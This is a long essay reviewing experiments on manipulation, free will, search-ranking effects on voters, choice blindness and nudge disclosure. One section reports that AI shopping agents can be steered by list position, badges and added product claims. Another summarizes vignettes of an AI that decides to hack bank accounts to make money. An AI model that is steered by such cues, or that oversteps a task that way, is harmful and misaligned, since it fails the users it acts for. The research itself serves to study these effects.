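The intention also seems to matter only when it is aimed at what the person does. In an experiment by Lagnado and Channon, a wife gives her sick husband an overdose and the ambulance centre then ignores her call. People didn't blame the centre any less when the overdose was deliberate. Phillips and Shaw point out that the wife may have wanted her husband to die, but she never planned for the centre to ignore her. By this reasoning, people should see the booking company as controlling Tom when he books the coastal hotel it wanted him to choose.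 They may be less troubled by a company that wants his attention but doesn't care which video he watches.

Phillips and Shaw asked about blame, which is a poor measure of how free people think someone is. People can blame someone less out of pity, and nobody would blame Tom for going to the beach anyway, so researchers have to ask about freedom directly.

### Taking manipulation apart

Murray and Lombrozo (2017) asked about free will in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 participants, using six stories in which a chain of events leads to a death.

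In one of the stories, Cedric is having breakfast across from a businessman outside a Manhattan bistro when something falls from a skyscraper into a cup of coffee. In both versions, the businessman jumps up and knocks the table over, meaning to kill Cedric, who falls backwards, hits his head and dies. In one, a pigeon drops a nut, and the businessman decides he would rather kill someone than be scalded. In the other, a tourist who wants Cedric dead drops a pill containing a drug that makes the businessman desperate to kill.

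The first experiment compared these extremes. The others added the differences between the pigeon and the tourist one at a time. Participants did not hold the businessman reliably less responsible when a tourist dropped the nut by accident than when a pigeon dropped it. The same was true when the tourist dropped it on purpose, and even when the tourist foresaw that the businessman would jump up. Participants held him less responsible only when the tourist intended to affect him.

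The table gives average ratings of the businessman and his counterparts in the other stories, for the versions where they meant to kill. The combined score averages the ratings for free will, moral responsibility, blame and causation.

| What changes | Free will before (1–7) | Free will after | Fall in free will | Fall in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tourist intends the businessman to jump up, instead of only foreseeing it | 5.81 | 5.34 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
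| The tourist also intends Cedric's death | 5.43 | 4.72 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| The tourist uses the drug instead of the nut | 5.23 | 2.78 | 2.45 | 1.79 |
| A tourist with the drug replaces a pigeon with a nut | 5.62 | 2.64 | 2.98 | 2.22 |

The drug has by far the largest effect of any single change. It bypasses the businessman's own reasoning, whereas the falling nut gives him a situation to respond to. Without the drug, participants still tended to agree that the businessman exercised free will, even when the tourist had planned the whole killing (the average stayed above the midpoint of 4). Ratings of free will fell further than the combined score in every row. Studies that measure only blame may therefore understate how much freedom people think manipulation takes away.

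The effects of intention alone are less certain. Murray and Lombrozo tested differences in the combined score, but not in free will separately. Two of their samples also read the same version, in which the tourist uses the nut to get Cedric killed, but rated the businessman's free will differently, at 4.72 and 5.23. That gap is about as large as the effect of the tourist intending him to jump up.

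The smaller effects are also hard to interpret. When the businessman intended Cedric's death, participants held the tourist less responsible too, although the tourist had already dropped the nut and the businessman could not have influenced that. People may simply hold anyone less responsible when somebody else in the story wants the same result. Only the two experiments with the drug showed the tourist's part reducing the businessman's responsibility reliably more than the reverse. Murray and Lombrozo suggest that earlier findings about manipulation, including Phillips and Shaw's, could partly reflect this general tendency.

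Their own explanation is that people judge responsibility by how dependably an outcome follows from someone's intentions. Romeo will find a way around a wall that separates him from Juliet, but iron filings blocked from a magnet will stay where they are. The more dependably the outcome follows from one person's aims, the less it depends on anyone else's. This explanation fits the contrast between Tom's booking company and Nora's heatwave.

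However, the experiments never included a drug that fell into the coffee by accident, so they can't show whether bypassing matters on its own or only when somebody intends it. An experiment by Feltz, which Murray and Lombrozo describe, partly fills the gap. Participants thought a brain tumour reduced a man's responsibility significantly less than an intentional manipulator did, which favours Goertzel's view. Feltz also asked people about Pereboom's four versions of Plum and got different ratings for each. Only direct manipulation brought the average below the midpoint, so people still thought a man was responsible if his community had trained him to be selfish. People thus treat culture as a milder influence than Heylighen did when he said it severely limits freedom.

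Ratings of free will are a poor test of domination. Nahmias and colleagues found that people distinguish someone who is being manipulated from someone whom others merely could manipulate. That agrees with Frankfurt about Jones and the silent intervener, but Pettit claims that an unused power makes people unfree in a different sense.

### When the influencer is an AI

The pigeon's counterparts in the other stories included inanimate objects and robots, none of which had intentions. The experiments therefore didn't test how people would judge an AI system with aims of its own, which is what Goertzel had in mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) offers one way to describe such a system without settling whether it has a mind. It treats a system as having intent if the system behaves as if it were reasoning about an incentive and pursuing it.

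Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge stories about an AI of this kind. In one, Henry Brown asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and it decides to hack into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at about 74 and Henry's at about 50. The ratings barely changed when the AI also chose the goal itself, in pursuit of power. But when Henry told it to hack the bank, the AI's blame fell to 47 and his rose to 87. People evidently judge such a system differently from an animal such as a pigeon.

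In a further study with 160 participants, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. When the AI told a person to make money by hacking the bank, participants rated the person's blame at about 87. When the AI only told the person to make money and the hacking was the person's own idea, the rating was about 94. Being told exactly which crime to commit reduced the person's blame only slightly. But the person knew what the AI wanted and could have refused, so this is closer to following bad advice than to being steered without knowing it. Participants rated blame and causation, not freedom.

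In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants playing for real money chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while a charity got 40. Another 633 participants could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the choosers, who lost three points for each one spent. The punishers spent an average of 5.41 points on selfish choosers who had received no advice. They spent about a fifth less on selfish choosers whom an adviser had encouraged to be selfish, averaging 4.35 points if the adviser was human and 4.33 if it was an AI.

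The evaluators had read that the AI produced text by predicting the next word, which makes it sound as if it has no aims. If an adviser's intentions excused the people who were advised, the evaluators should have excused people more when the adviser was human. However, the evaluators may have attributed an aim to whoever instructed the AI, and the influence was again not hidden.

Experiments on driving give mixed results on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. So a hidden AI influencer may not affect judgments in the same way as the tourist.

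### Does ranking a list go around a person's reasoning?

Recommenders don't influence people by drugging their coffee, and Murray and Lombrozo acknowledge that such direct bypassing is very rare. The practical question is whether ranking is more like the pill or the nut.

Strictly speaking, a ranked list seldom bypasses anyone. Someone who takes the first acceptable hotel on the list will book a different one if she starts wanting a swimming pool, so her own desires still help determine what she does. The company has changed the situation she responds to, as the tourist does with the nut, and people mostly think that this leaves free will intact.

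Yet the company decides which hotels she reaches, and she deliberates only about those. In an experiment by Sripada, people held a man less responsible for a killing when an evil scientist had manipulated him, apparently partly because the scientist had distorted the information available to him. A list that hides the better hotels on the ninth page could also limit her freedom by distorting the information available to her, without bypassing her reasoning.

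Position might also influence her less openly. If she books the top hotel because she believes the site puts the best ones first, she is reasoning, though from a false belief if hotels pay for their places. Telling her about the payments would let her reconsider. But if the top hotel seems more attractive because it is at the top, and she doesn't notice this effect, the influence comes closer to bypassing, and telling her the truth may not help much. Murray and Lombrozo suggest that some nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them, may be an indirect form of bypassing. Philosophers disagree about which influences are manipulative, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, this disagreement is most apparent in discussions of nudges.

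People asked about everyday influences of this kind still see a good deal of freedom. In *Not what I expected!*, Samuel Murray and Thomas Nadelhoffer described to participants psychology experiments in which small cues affect what people do. In one, people agreed to donate their organs more often when donation was the default, which is a reasonable comparison for the top of a list. Participants rated the free will of a person in that experiment at an average of 7.44 out of 9. Across all the cues, the averages ranged from 7.1 to 7.6.

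These ratings are high, but without a rating for someone under no such influence, we can't tell whether the cue lowered them. Participants also leaned towards thinking that the person in the organ-donor case was aware of the cue (an average of 6.02 out of 9), so they may have been judging an influence that they believed he could see and resist.

Another result gives a reason to doubt ordinary judgments about freedom. Murray and Nadelhoffer told participants that 32, 62 or 92 per cent of people exposed to a cue had cheated or helped someone, compared with 21 per cent of people who weren't exposed. The percentage made no detectable difference to how much free will participants attributed to someone exposed to the cue. If freedom has anything to do with control, a cue that changes what most people do would seem to matter more than one that changes what a few do. Participants who were more surprised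 by the experiments attributed less free will but more responsibility, so the two judgments can move in opposite directions.

An influence could also change how people judge it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises the possibility that users will come to see covert influence that bypasses their reason as legitimate persuasion. Goertzel has a similar worry about people who grow up under a global brain. If they no longer minded being steered, they might rate Tom's free will highly no matter how closely the booking company controlled him.

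## Laboratory experiments: how the order of a list changes choices

Heylighen pictured users who scroll as far down a list as they want. Ordinary usage data can't test this, because someone who stops at the first result may have found what they needed. Experimenters therefore give people a question with a known answer and change where the page that answers it appears in the list. Anyone who misses that page has stopped before finding what they were looking for.

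### Search results in reverse order

Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007, *In Google we trust*) gave students at Cornell University ten search tasks each and tracked their eye movements. Some tasks were to find a particular website and the rest to find a fact. One group saw Google's results in their normal order, another saw the first two results swapped, and a third saw all ten results in reverse order.

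The Cornell Daily Sun reported that 22 undergraduates took part. They spent an average of 10.9 seconds looking over the results when these were in reverse order, compared with 6.5 seconds in the normal order and 5.8 seconds when the first two were swapped. The extra time suggests that the students who saw reversed lists sensed a problem, but they still clicked the top link more than any other, and Pan and colleagues found that they succeeded less often.

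Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, asked 30 science undergraduates in Dublin 16 questions about computing, such as who invented the programming language Java. The students thought they were using Google, but a simulation returned some lists in the normal order and others in reverse. In normal lists, 70 per cent of first clicks went to Google's top result. In reversed lists, that result came last and got 10 per cent of first clicks, while 41 per cent went to Google's tenth result, which was now at the top.

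Another 14 students then ranked a sample of the same results, shown in random order, and largely agreed with Google's order. So students could recognise the best results when they had to compare all ten, but those who were searching often clicked before looking at them all.

In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) of Microsoft moved the best result to different places on the first page of results. When it was low on the page, people took longer and found it less often, especially if they were looking for a fact. They seldom looked at the lower results, and they tried the top ones even when those seemed less relevant.

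None of these people had to look beyond a single page of ten results, so Heylighen's claim is wrong if it means that people will reliably keep looking until they find what they want. He could reply that students have little reason to care who invented Java, and that people search harder when the answer matters to them. That is plausible, but the Cornell students did search harder and still did worse.

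### The German replication

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the Cornell experiment with 25 German students in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (2018) and got a more encouraging result. Students who saw the results in reverse order spent 37.6 seconds per task looking at them, against 16.5 seconds for those who saw the normal order. Position affected where the students looked more than relevance did, but relevance had much more effect on what they clicked.

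In the normal order, Google's top result got about 80 per cent of first clicks. At the bottom of the page it still got about 50 per cent, five times its share in Dublin. These users behaved much like the one Heylighen had in mind, who looks further when the first suggestions are poor. But position still mattered, since the same result got fewer clicks at the bottom of the page, and the five results at the bottom of the normal list, which nobody chose there, got some clicks once they were at the top.

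The German study split 25 people into three groups, so each had only about eight. Most of them studied library and information management or a related subject, and Schultheiß and colleagues suspect that courses on web searching influenced their choices. The students also rated the relevance of the results themselves after finishing each task, whereas at Cornell five outsiders had judged it. Schultheiß and colleagues regard this as an improvement, because relevance depends on the searcher. But a student who had just found the answer on a page had a reason to call it relevant, so the ratings may partly reflect the clicks they are supposed to explain.

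The replication therefore gives the optimistic view some support, but not enough to justify it. It shows that people with some training can find a good result at the bottom of a short list if they spend more than twice as long looking.

### When it makes sense to trust the order

Clicking the top result without reading the others is often sensible. Suppose that reading all ten summaries takes 20 seconds and opening a useless page wastes 30. A searcher who clicks the top result immediately loses no time if it is right. If it is wrong, they spend 30 seconds on the page and then 20 on the summaries. If the top result is right 80 per cent of the time, the average loss is 10 seconds (0.2 × 50), half the time it takes to read all the summaries first. With these numbers, clicking immediately saves time on average whenever the top result is right more than 60 per cent of the time.

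People who had used Google for years had good reason to think it passed this test, and nobody told them that the experimenters had reversed the list. Their mistakes could therefore come from a reasonable but false belief. If so, the mistakes should stop once people have evidence that the ranking is bad. The Cornell students who saw reversed lists had ten pages on which to learn this, and their success rate still suffered. But ten pages may be too few to overturn a habit formed over years of good results.

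Keane and colleagues also doubt that trust is the whole explanation, because two of them had found the same bias when the results appeared as simple text lists. They think people may instead take the first satisfactory item, as in the stopping model. That habit doesn't depend on what people believe about the search engine, so evidence that the ranking is bad wouldn't necessarily change it. The experiments so far can't show how much of the position effect comes from trust and how much from this habit.

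Someone who relies on a good ranking loses no more freedom than someone who relies on a good doctor, provided they would notice if the ranking went wrong. With a factual question they often would, because the page wouldn't contain the answer. With a question of opinion, they get no such signal. A voter who reads five persuasive articles in favor of one candidate may never learn that the next page had just as many for the other.

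### Biased rankings and undecided voters

In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on how the order of search results affects voting choices, and Epstein (2023) included them in testimony to the US Senate. In the first four, participants read short biographies of two candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on a mock search engine before voting again. Everyone could open the same 30 real web pages, but the order varied. One group saw pages favouring one candidate first, another saw pages favouring the opponent first, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

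The largest of these experiments had 2,100 American participants and used Australia's 2010 election, which they knew little about. Beforehand, about 45 per cent of each group given a biased order preferred Julia Gillard to Tony Abbott. Afterwards, 70 per cent of those who saw pro-Gillard pages first preferred her, compared with 33 per cent of those who saw pro-Abbott pages first, a gap of 37 percentage points produced by the order alone.

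Epstein and Robertson instead report a "vote manipulation power" of 37.1 per cent, which means that the number of people who supported the candidate their ranking favoured rose by 37.1 per cent, from 701 to 961. The group had 1,400 people, so the favoured candidates gained about 19 percentage points, not 37.

The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 national election, with 2,150 undecided voters who knew the three main candidates well. Support for the favoured candidate rose from 728 people to 805, an increase of 10.6 per cent, or less than 4 percentage points. Among the Americans, too, the effect was only half as large on those who knew more about the candidates. Rankings seem to have the most influence over people who know least about a subject, who also have the most reason to search.

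Few participants appeared to notice the bias. In the first small experiment, 75 per cent showed no awareness of it. When the researchers disguised it by making the third result a page that favoured the other candidate, 91.4 per cent of the large American sample and 99.5 per cent of the Indian one showed no awareness. These figures are probably too high, because anyone who noticed the bias but didn't mind it would count as unaware. To avoid leading questions, the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" participants, and counted as aware those who said yes and then described the bias in writing.

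Support for the favoured candidate rose by 45.0 per cent among the 120 Americans who noticed the bias in the ranking and by 36.3 per cent among everyone else. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that awareness strengthened the effect, but there is no sign that it protected anyone. Heylighen attributed unconscious influence to a lack of effort, but these people were conscious of the bias and their awareness apparently made no difference, although nobody had warned them or explained the ranking.

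Epstein and Robertson also estimated what such bias could do to a real election. If 80 per cent of voters are online, 10 per cent of those are undecided, and a biased ranking raises support for one candidate among them by 25 per cent, it could overturn a margin of 2 per cent (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25). This assumes that all those undecided voters research the candidates on the biased search engine, that the effect lasts until they vote, and that nothing else they hear cancels it. With the Indian figure of 10.6 per cent in place of 25, the margin falls to about 0.8 per cent, and it could be lower with three candidates. An effect of that size would still decide some close elections. The experiments tested deliberately biased rankings, and they provide no evidence that any search engine has ranked candidates this way.

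Later experiments have reproduced the effect. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018) found a 39.0 per cent shift in voting preferences in a study of 3,600 people in 39 countries. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) tested subjects other than elections, using data from 2016. Their 1,137 American participants had no strong views on the topic they researched. Biased rankings raised support for the favoured opinion by 25.0 per cent on artificial intelligence, 30.9 per cent on fracking and 17.8 per cent on whether sexual orientation is innate. The researchers didn't disguise the bias in the AI experiment, and 38.2 per cent of those who saw a biased ranking noticed it.

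All these experiments measured opinions right after a single search. A 2025 study from Epstein's group, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can shift opinions by increasingly large amounts. But Epstein or his group took part in all of this follow-up work, so an independent experiment that followed voters through a whole campaign would be more informative than another short one.

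### AI agents that read the list

An item's position in a list affects people's choices partly because they get tired of reading. An AI agent that acts for a user, for example by comparing products and buying one, can easily read everything on a page, so using one would solve the problem if limited attention were the only cause.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested this in a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. In each version they shuffled the products at random and varied the prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose a product for a typical person. Because position was unrelated to quality, any preference for a position was due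 to the position itself.

All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. If Claude chose a product 4.5 per cent of the time in the bottom right corner, it chose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price, while for Gemini it offset a 17 per cent increase.

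Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced its effect, which persisted when they were given a plain text list instead of a web page. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a user who had learned to correct for the old bias would have corrected in the wrong direction. The shop could also steer the models with its "Overall Pick" badge, which raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10 per cent to between 20 and 43 per cent, depending on the model. A user who lets an agent choose may therefore still be following the shop's preferences.

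Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure such influences in money. They show a model two products with the same specifications, price and ratings, and add a sentence to one description, such as a claim that over 10,000 customers chose it. Then they raise the price of that product until the model picks it only half the time, and take the extra price as the value of the sentence. For GPT-4o, this claim was worth 12.9 per cent, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones, and a dull sentence about a serial number was worth 2 per cent. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the added sentence almost every time in both cases, so counting choices would not have shown the difference.

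Each product came first in half the trials, so a model with no position bias would have chosen the first option 50 per cent of the time. Over 14,976 trials, GPT-4o chose it 56.3 per cent of the time, and about 65 per cent when the added sentence had little influence. Buecheler and colleagues then tested the effect of position alone, using two identical products with no added sentence. At equal prices, every model nearly always chose the first one. The table shows how much more the first product could cost before each model chose it only half the time.

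| Model | Value of first place |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% |
| Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B | more than 80% |

For the first four models, position does little more than break ties. This matters a great deal to sellers, but a buyer loses almost nothing when an agent picks the first of two identical products. A buyer who used GPT-4o mini, however, could overpay by about $18 on the $130 headphones, and the last two models hardly responded to price.

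First place had far less effect here than in the mock shop, where the top row could offset a doubling of the price. The models and layouts differed, but the difficulty of the choice may also explain the gap. When two products differ only in price, the cheaper one is plainly better. The products in the shop also differed in brand, rating and reviews, so none was clearly best. Guan and Cutrell saw a similar pattern in people, who did better when the right result was easy to recognise. If this explanation is correct, agents will protect users from position effects least when the options are hardest to compare, which is also when people most want help.

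Most of these models are older than the ones people use now. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Nova Micro and the two Llama models came out in 2024, and the three in the mock shop came out in 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are more recent, but Anthropic has since released stronger models.

Evidence on newer models is mixed. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), changing the positions of the options reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 8 percentage points on one set of tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by 1 point on one set and rose by 2 on another. But claims about popularity, such as that a product had sold more than 50,000 units, reduced accuracy on shopping tasks by 18.5 to 24.5 points across the models tested. A model can therefore be little affected by position and still be easy to influence in other ways.

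Order can also determine whether a capable model notices a problem. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to compare a machine learning experiment with a copy that contained a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the models whose answers depended most visibly on which version came first. When it chose correctly in only one order, it identified the flaw in 92 per cent of its explanations for the correct choice. Like the Dublin students, it could recognise the better option but didn't always do so when the order changed.

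### When popularity sets the order

The experiments so far used lists that somebody had arranged. In many real lists, clicks partly determine the next ranking. Keane and colleagues warned that a search engine could therefore overpromote a page that happened to become popular early.

In 2006, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts used their Music Lab experiment to test how seeing other people's choices affects which songs succeed. Participants chose among the same 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online markets. When they could see how often others had downloaded each song, success was more unequal and different songs became hits in different markets. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of popularity. Nobody chose which songs became hits. Later analyses, however, found that good songs tended to recover as more people made their choices.

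Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the Music Lab experiment with AI agents. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. All 13 models followed the crowd when they could see how many recommendations each song had, and 12 followed it more when the list also put the most popular songs first. With the songs in that order, the agents' collective choices moved on average about four times as far from their independent judgments as people's had, and the agents were less able to recover from a bad start. The comparison is rough, because the people had listened to the songs and downloaded them. More capable models generally followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level.

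## Laboratory experiments: do warnings and explanations undo hidden influence?

Heylighen thought that people could notice hidden influences if they made the effort, and that they could examine and reject a recommender's influence once the recommender explained its recommendations. Psychologists have tested both ideas, mostly without recommenders.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their experiments, as Wu recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. They described differences they thought they saw between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

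The stockings study shows that position influenced the group's choices, but not which people it influenced. In the Lund University experiment with switched faces, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), researchers were able to identify individuals who gave a reason that could not be true. An experimenter held up two photographs of women, and participants pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then slid that photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 choices, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the other face instead.

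The 120 participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even counting those they mentioned afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice choice blindness. Independent raters found the reasons participants gave for swapped faces as certain, detailed and emotional as their reasons for real choices. Participants sometimes mentioned features that only the swapped face had. At other times their reasons fitted only the face they had chosen, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn.

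Wu recently repeated the experiment with answers written by AI. Fifty people compared pairs of answers online and picked the one they thought was better. Four times per person, the next page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to report 91 per cent of these 200 swaps. One participant had picked an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. The swapped answer said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

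A confident, detailed reason is therefore weak evidence of what caused the choice. Many of the reasons people give for their real choices may still be accurate, but we can't identify the accurate ones by how sure people sound. A traveller who says she chose the top-ranked hotel for its pool may be right, or the ranking may have drawn her to the hotel before she thought of the pool. These experiments can't show how often a ranking leads people to choose first and find a reason later, because the swap comes after the choice and a ranking acts before it.

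### Noticing without saying so

Participants may notice the swaps and keep quiet. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that follow-up interviews had ruled out fear of speaking up. But in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported only about 10 per cent of swaps at the time and more than half of them later.

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) investigated this with 64 people, who each saw eight swaps on a computer. The researchers measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards they revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs.

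| Pictures | Swaps reported at the time | Unreported swaps identified later |
|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs | 56% | 83% |
| Black-and-white faces | 60% | 29% |

On average, pupils widened after a swap even when the participant said nothing. Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5 per cent of the swaps they didn't report, but the share differed greatly between the two kinds of picture. Participants failed to identify most of the unreported face swaps, and about a third of the face pairs they did pick out had never been swapped. Johansson used faces too, so his participants may have noticed a smaller share than the average. He also swapped the pictures with a conjuring trick instead of on a computer screen, so his participants were less likely to suspect a technical fault.

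These results partly support Heylighen, because people notice more than the early experiments implied. But people who noticed often didn't object. Ten of the people who saw photographs never reported a swap during the experiment, though all ten said afterwards that they had noticed. Nine had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. Someone who gets an odd recommendation may likewise assume that the system is working as intended.

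### Effort and conviction

Heylighen's claim about effort has some direct support. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 students, but interviewed each student about one of the three swapped choices. Before the student saw the photograph again, the interviewer guided them back through the moment of choosing, asking what they had looked at first and what happened next, but never why they had chosen as they did. Students detected 80 per cent of the swaps with these interviews and 33 per cent without them. They noticed 32 per cent of the swaps immediately with an interview, and 10 per cent without one.

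The interviewer knew about the swap and may have given something away, although Petitmengin and colleagues checked the recordings for hints about the faces. The effect is probably too large for this to be the whole explanation. The interviews lasted from 17 to 45 minutes and the average choice took 3.3 seconds, so even the shortest interview took about 300 times as long as the average choice. Goertzel's point about limited time fully applies here. The interviews also helped students remember which face they had chosen, which is easier than discovering what made them choose it.

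Measures that take less effort seem to help less. According to *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024), people told by the experimenter to look for swaps still miss them.

Having strong opinions doesn't guarantee that people will notice manipulation either. Before Sweden's 2010 election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with 12 policies that divided the left from the right (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly covered their answers with a different set. When asked to justify the altered answers, these participants corrected only 22 per cent of them, and 92 per cent of participants accepted a total score that put them in the opposing political camp. People who described themselves as politically certain or engaged were no more likely to correct an answer.

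The altered score also affected how they meant to vote. Ten per cent switched sides and 19 per cent went from a definite preference to being undecided, while voting intentions barely changed in a control group whose answers were left unaltered. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar experiment in Buenos Aires, where researchers altered the answers of 56 people a week before a presidential election. Participants detected 40 per cent of the changes and, unlike in the earlier experiment, none switched candidates. In an online version, the researchers altered the answers of 2,472 people, who detected 45 per cent of the changes. People were less confident in the altered answers even when they did not correct them, which suggests that they had partly registered the mismatch.

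Voters can therefore defend a policy they had just opposed and still support their candidate. Several of the Argentines said that strong feelings kept them from voting for the other side, so loyalty may keep voters from switching candidates when they are mistaken about their own views.

Heylighen relied on a habit of questioning every assumption, which neither experiment measured and which may help more than certainty or engagement. But the Swedish participants' descriptions of themselves did not predict who would notice, so Heylighen's confidence is not strong evidence that he would.

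### Telling people about a default

When people are warned about an influence, they don't have to notice it themselves. In 2015 the economist George Loewenstein and three colleagues published *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, an experiment on defaults, the options that take effect unless a person changes them. Participants filled in a hypothetical form stating what medical care they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. Some forms had preselected answers that favoured prolonging life, and others had preselected answers that favoured comfort. The researchers told some people about the default before they filled in the form, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The defaults still influenced the choices of both groups.

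Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found something similar with real money in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018). Participants could give part of their payment towards reducing carbon emissions, and a high default amount led them to give more. Telling them the default's purpose, that it might influence them, or both did not significantly weaken its effect. The experiment could have missed a small reduction, but the warnings evidently didn't remove the influence.

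The default may have kept its effect after disclosure because people tried to resist it and failed, or because they were content to follow it. A donor who cares about the climate may be glad of the push, and a patient may reasonably take a default as a hint about what doctors recommend. If people followed the default for reasons like these, its persisting effect doesn't threaten their autonomy, because they were knowingly taking advice.

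There is also a possibility between these two. Suppose that 40 per cent of patients would choose comfort care on a blank form and 60 per cent choose it when it is the default. If the default moves people in only one direction, a third of those who chose comfort care did so because of it. A patient who is told this still doesn't know whether she is in that third. She can look for her reasons, but the choice-blindness experiments suggest she will find some either way. Because she doesn't know whether there is anything to correct, she hasn't exactly accepted the influence, but she isn't too weak to resist it either.

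Testing a default that serves someone else's interests would help separate these explanations. If a hotel site admitted that it had preselected breakfast because breakfast is profitable, guests would have little reason to treat the selection as advice. Those who kept it might still want breakfast, so researchers would also need to know how many guests order it when nothing is preselected. Many participants in the medical and climate experiments could have approved of the defaults, so informed acceptance is more plausible there than it would be for a commercial ranking.

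### Warnings about rankings and AI text

Few people would ask for a biased account of an election, so if a biased ranking still sways them after a warning, it is less likely that they have accepted its influence. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues tested warnings in their study of 3,600 people. The shift towards the favoured candidate fell from 39.0 to 22.1 per cent when an alert told people that the ranking was biased, and to 13.8 per cent with a more detailed alert. People who saw the alerts also spent more time on results further down the list. The shift disappeared only when the search engine alternated between pages favouring each candidate.

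So the detailed alert removed almost two-thirds of the effect. This is good evidence for Heylighen's claim that people can resist an influence once someone has made it explicit. It contrasts with the earlier finding that people who noticed the bias on their own shifted at least as much as everyone else. Perhaps the alerts worked better because they made the problem clear, while people who only sensed a bias may not have known what to do about it.

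The remaining 13.8 per cent could remain even if voters try to correct for the ranking. A voter who has read the warning still doesn't know what the unread pages say, so she will find it hard to judge how far to adjust. Alternating the results shows her the missing arguments, which a warning can't do.

Warnings have done much worse against AI text. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, in which 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant, built on the now outdated model GPT-3, that suggested ways to continue their sentences and was set to favour one side. People who used it were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also moved in that direction. Most didn't notice its bias.

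*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports follow-up experiments that added warnings. Across two experiments with 2,582 participants, attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Warning people about possible bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, did not reduce the shift.

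Informed acceptance is possible here too, since a biased assistant can still suggest a good argument. But Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that the information in the suggestions didn't fully explain the shift, so writing with the assistant seems to have added to it. People may take a sentence they have just accepted into their own post as a sign of what they think. That would resemble what happened to the Swedish voters who argued for answers they had never given. It would also explain why a warning about the assistant does little, because by then people regard the argument as their own.

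These experiments measured attitudes soon after a single piece of writing, so they can't show whether people who use an assistant every day become more wary or less.

### Explanations that raise trust

Explaining a suggestion goes further than warning people about it. If explanations work as Heylighen hoped, they should make people accept good advice more often and bad advice less often.

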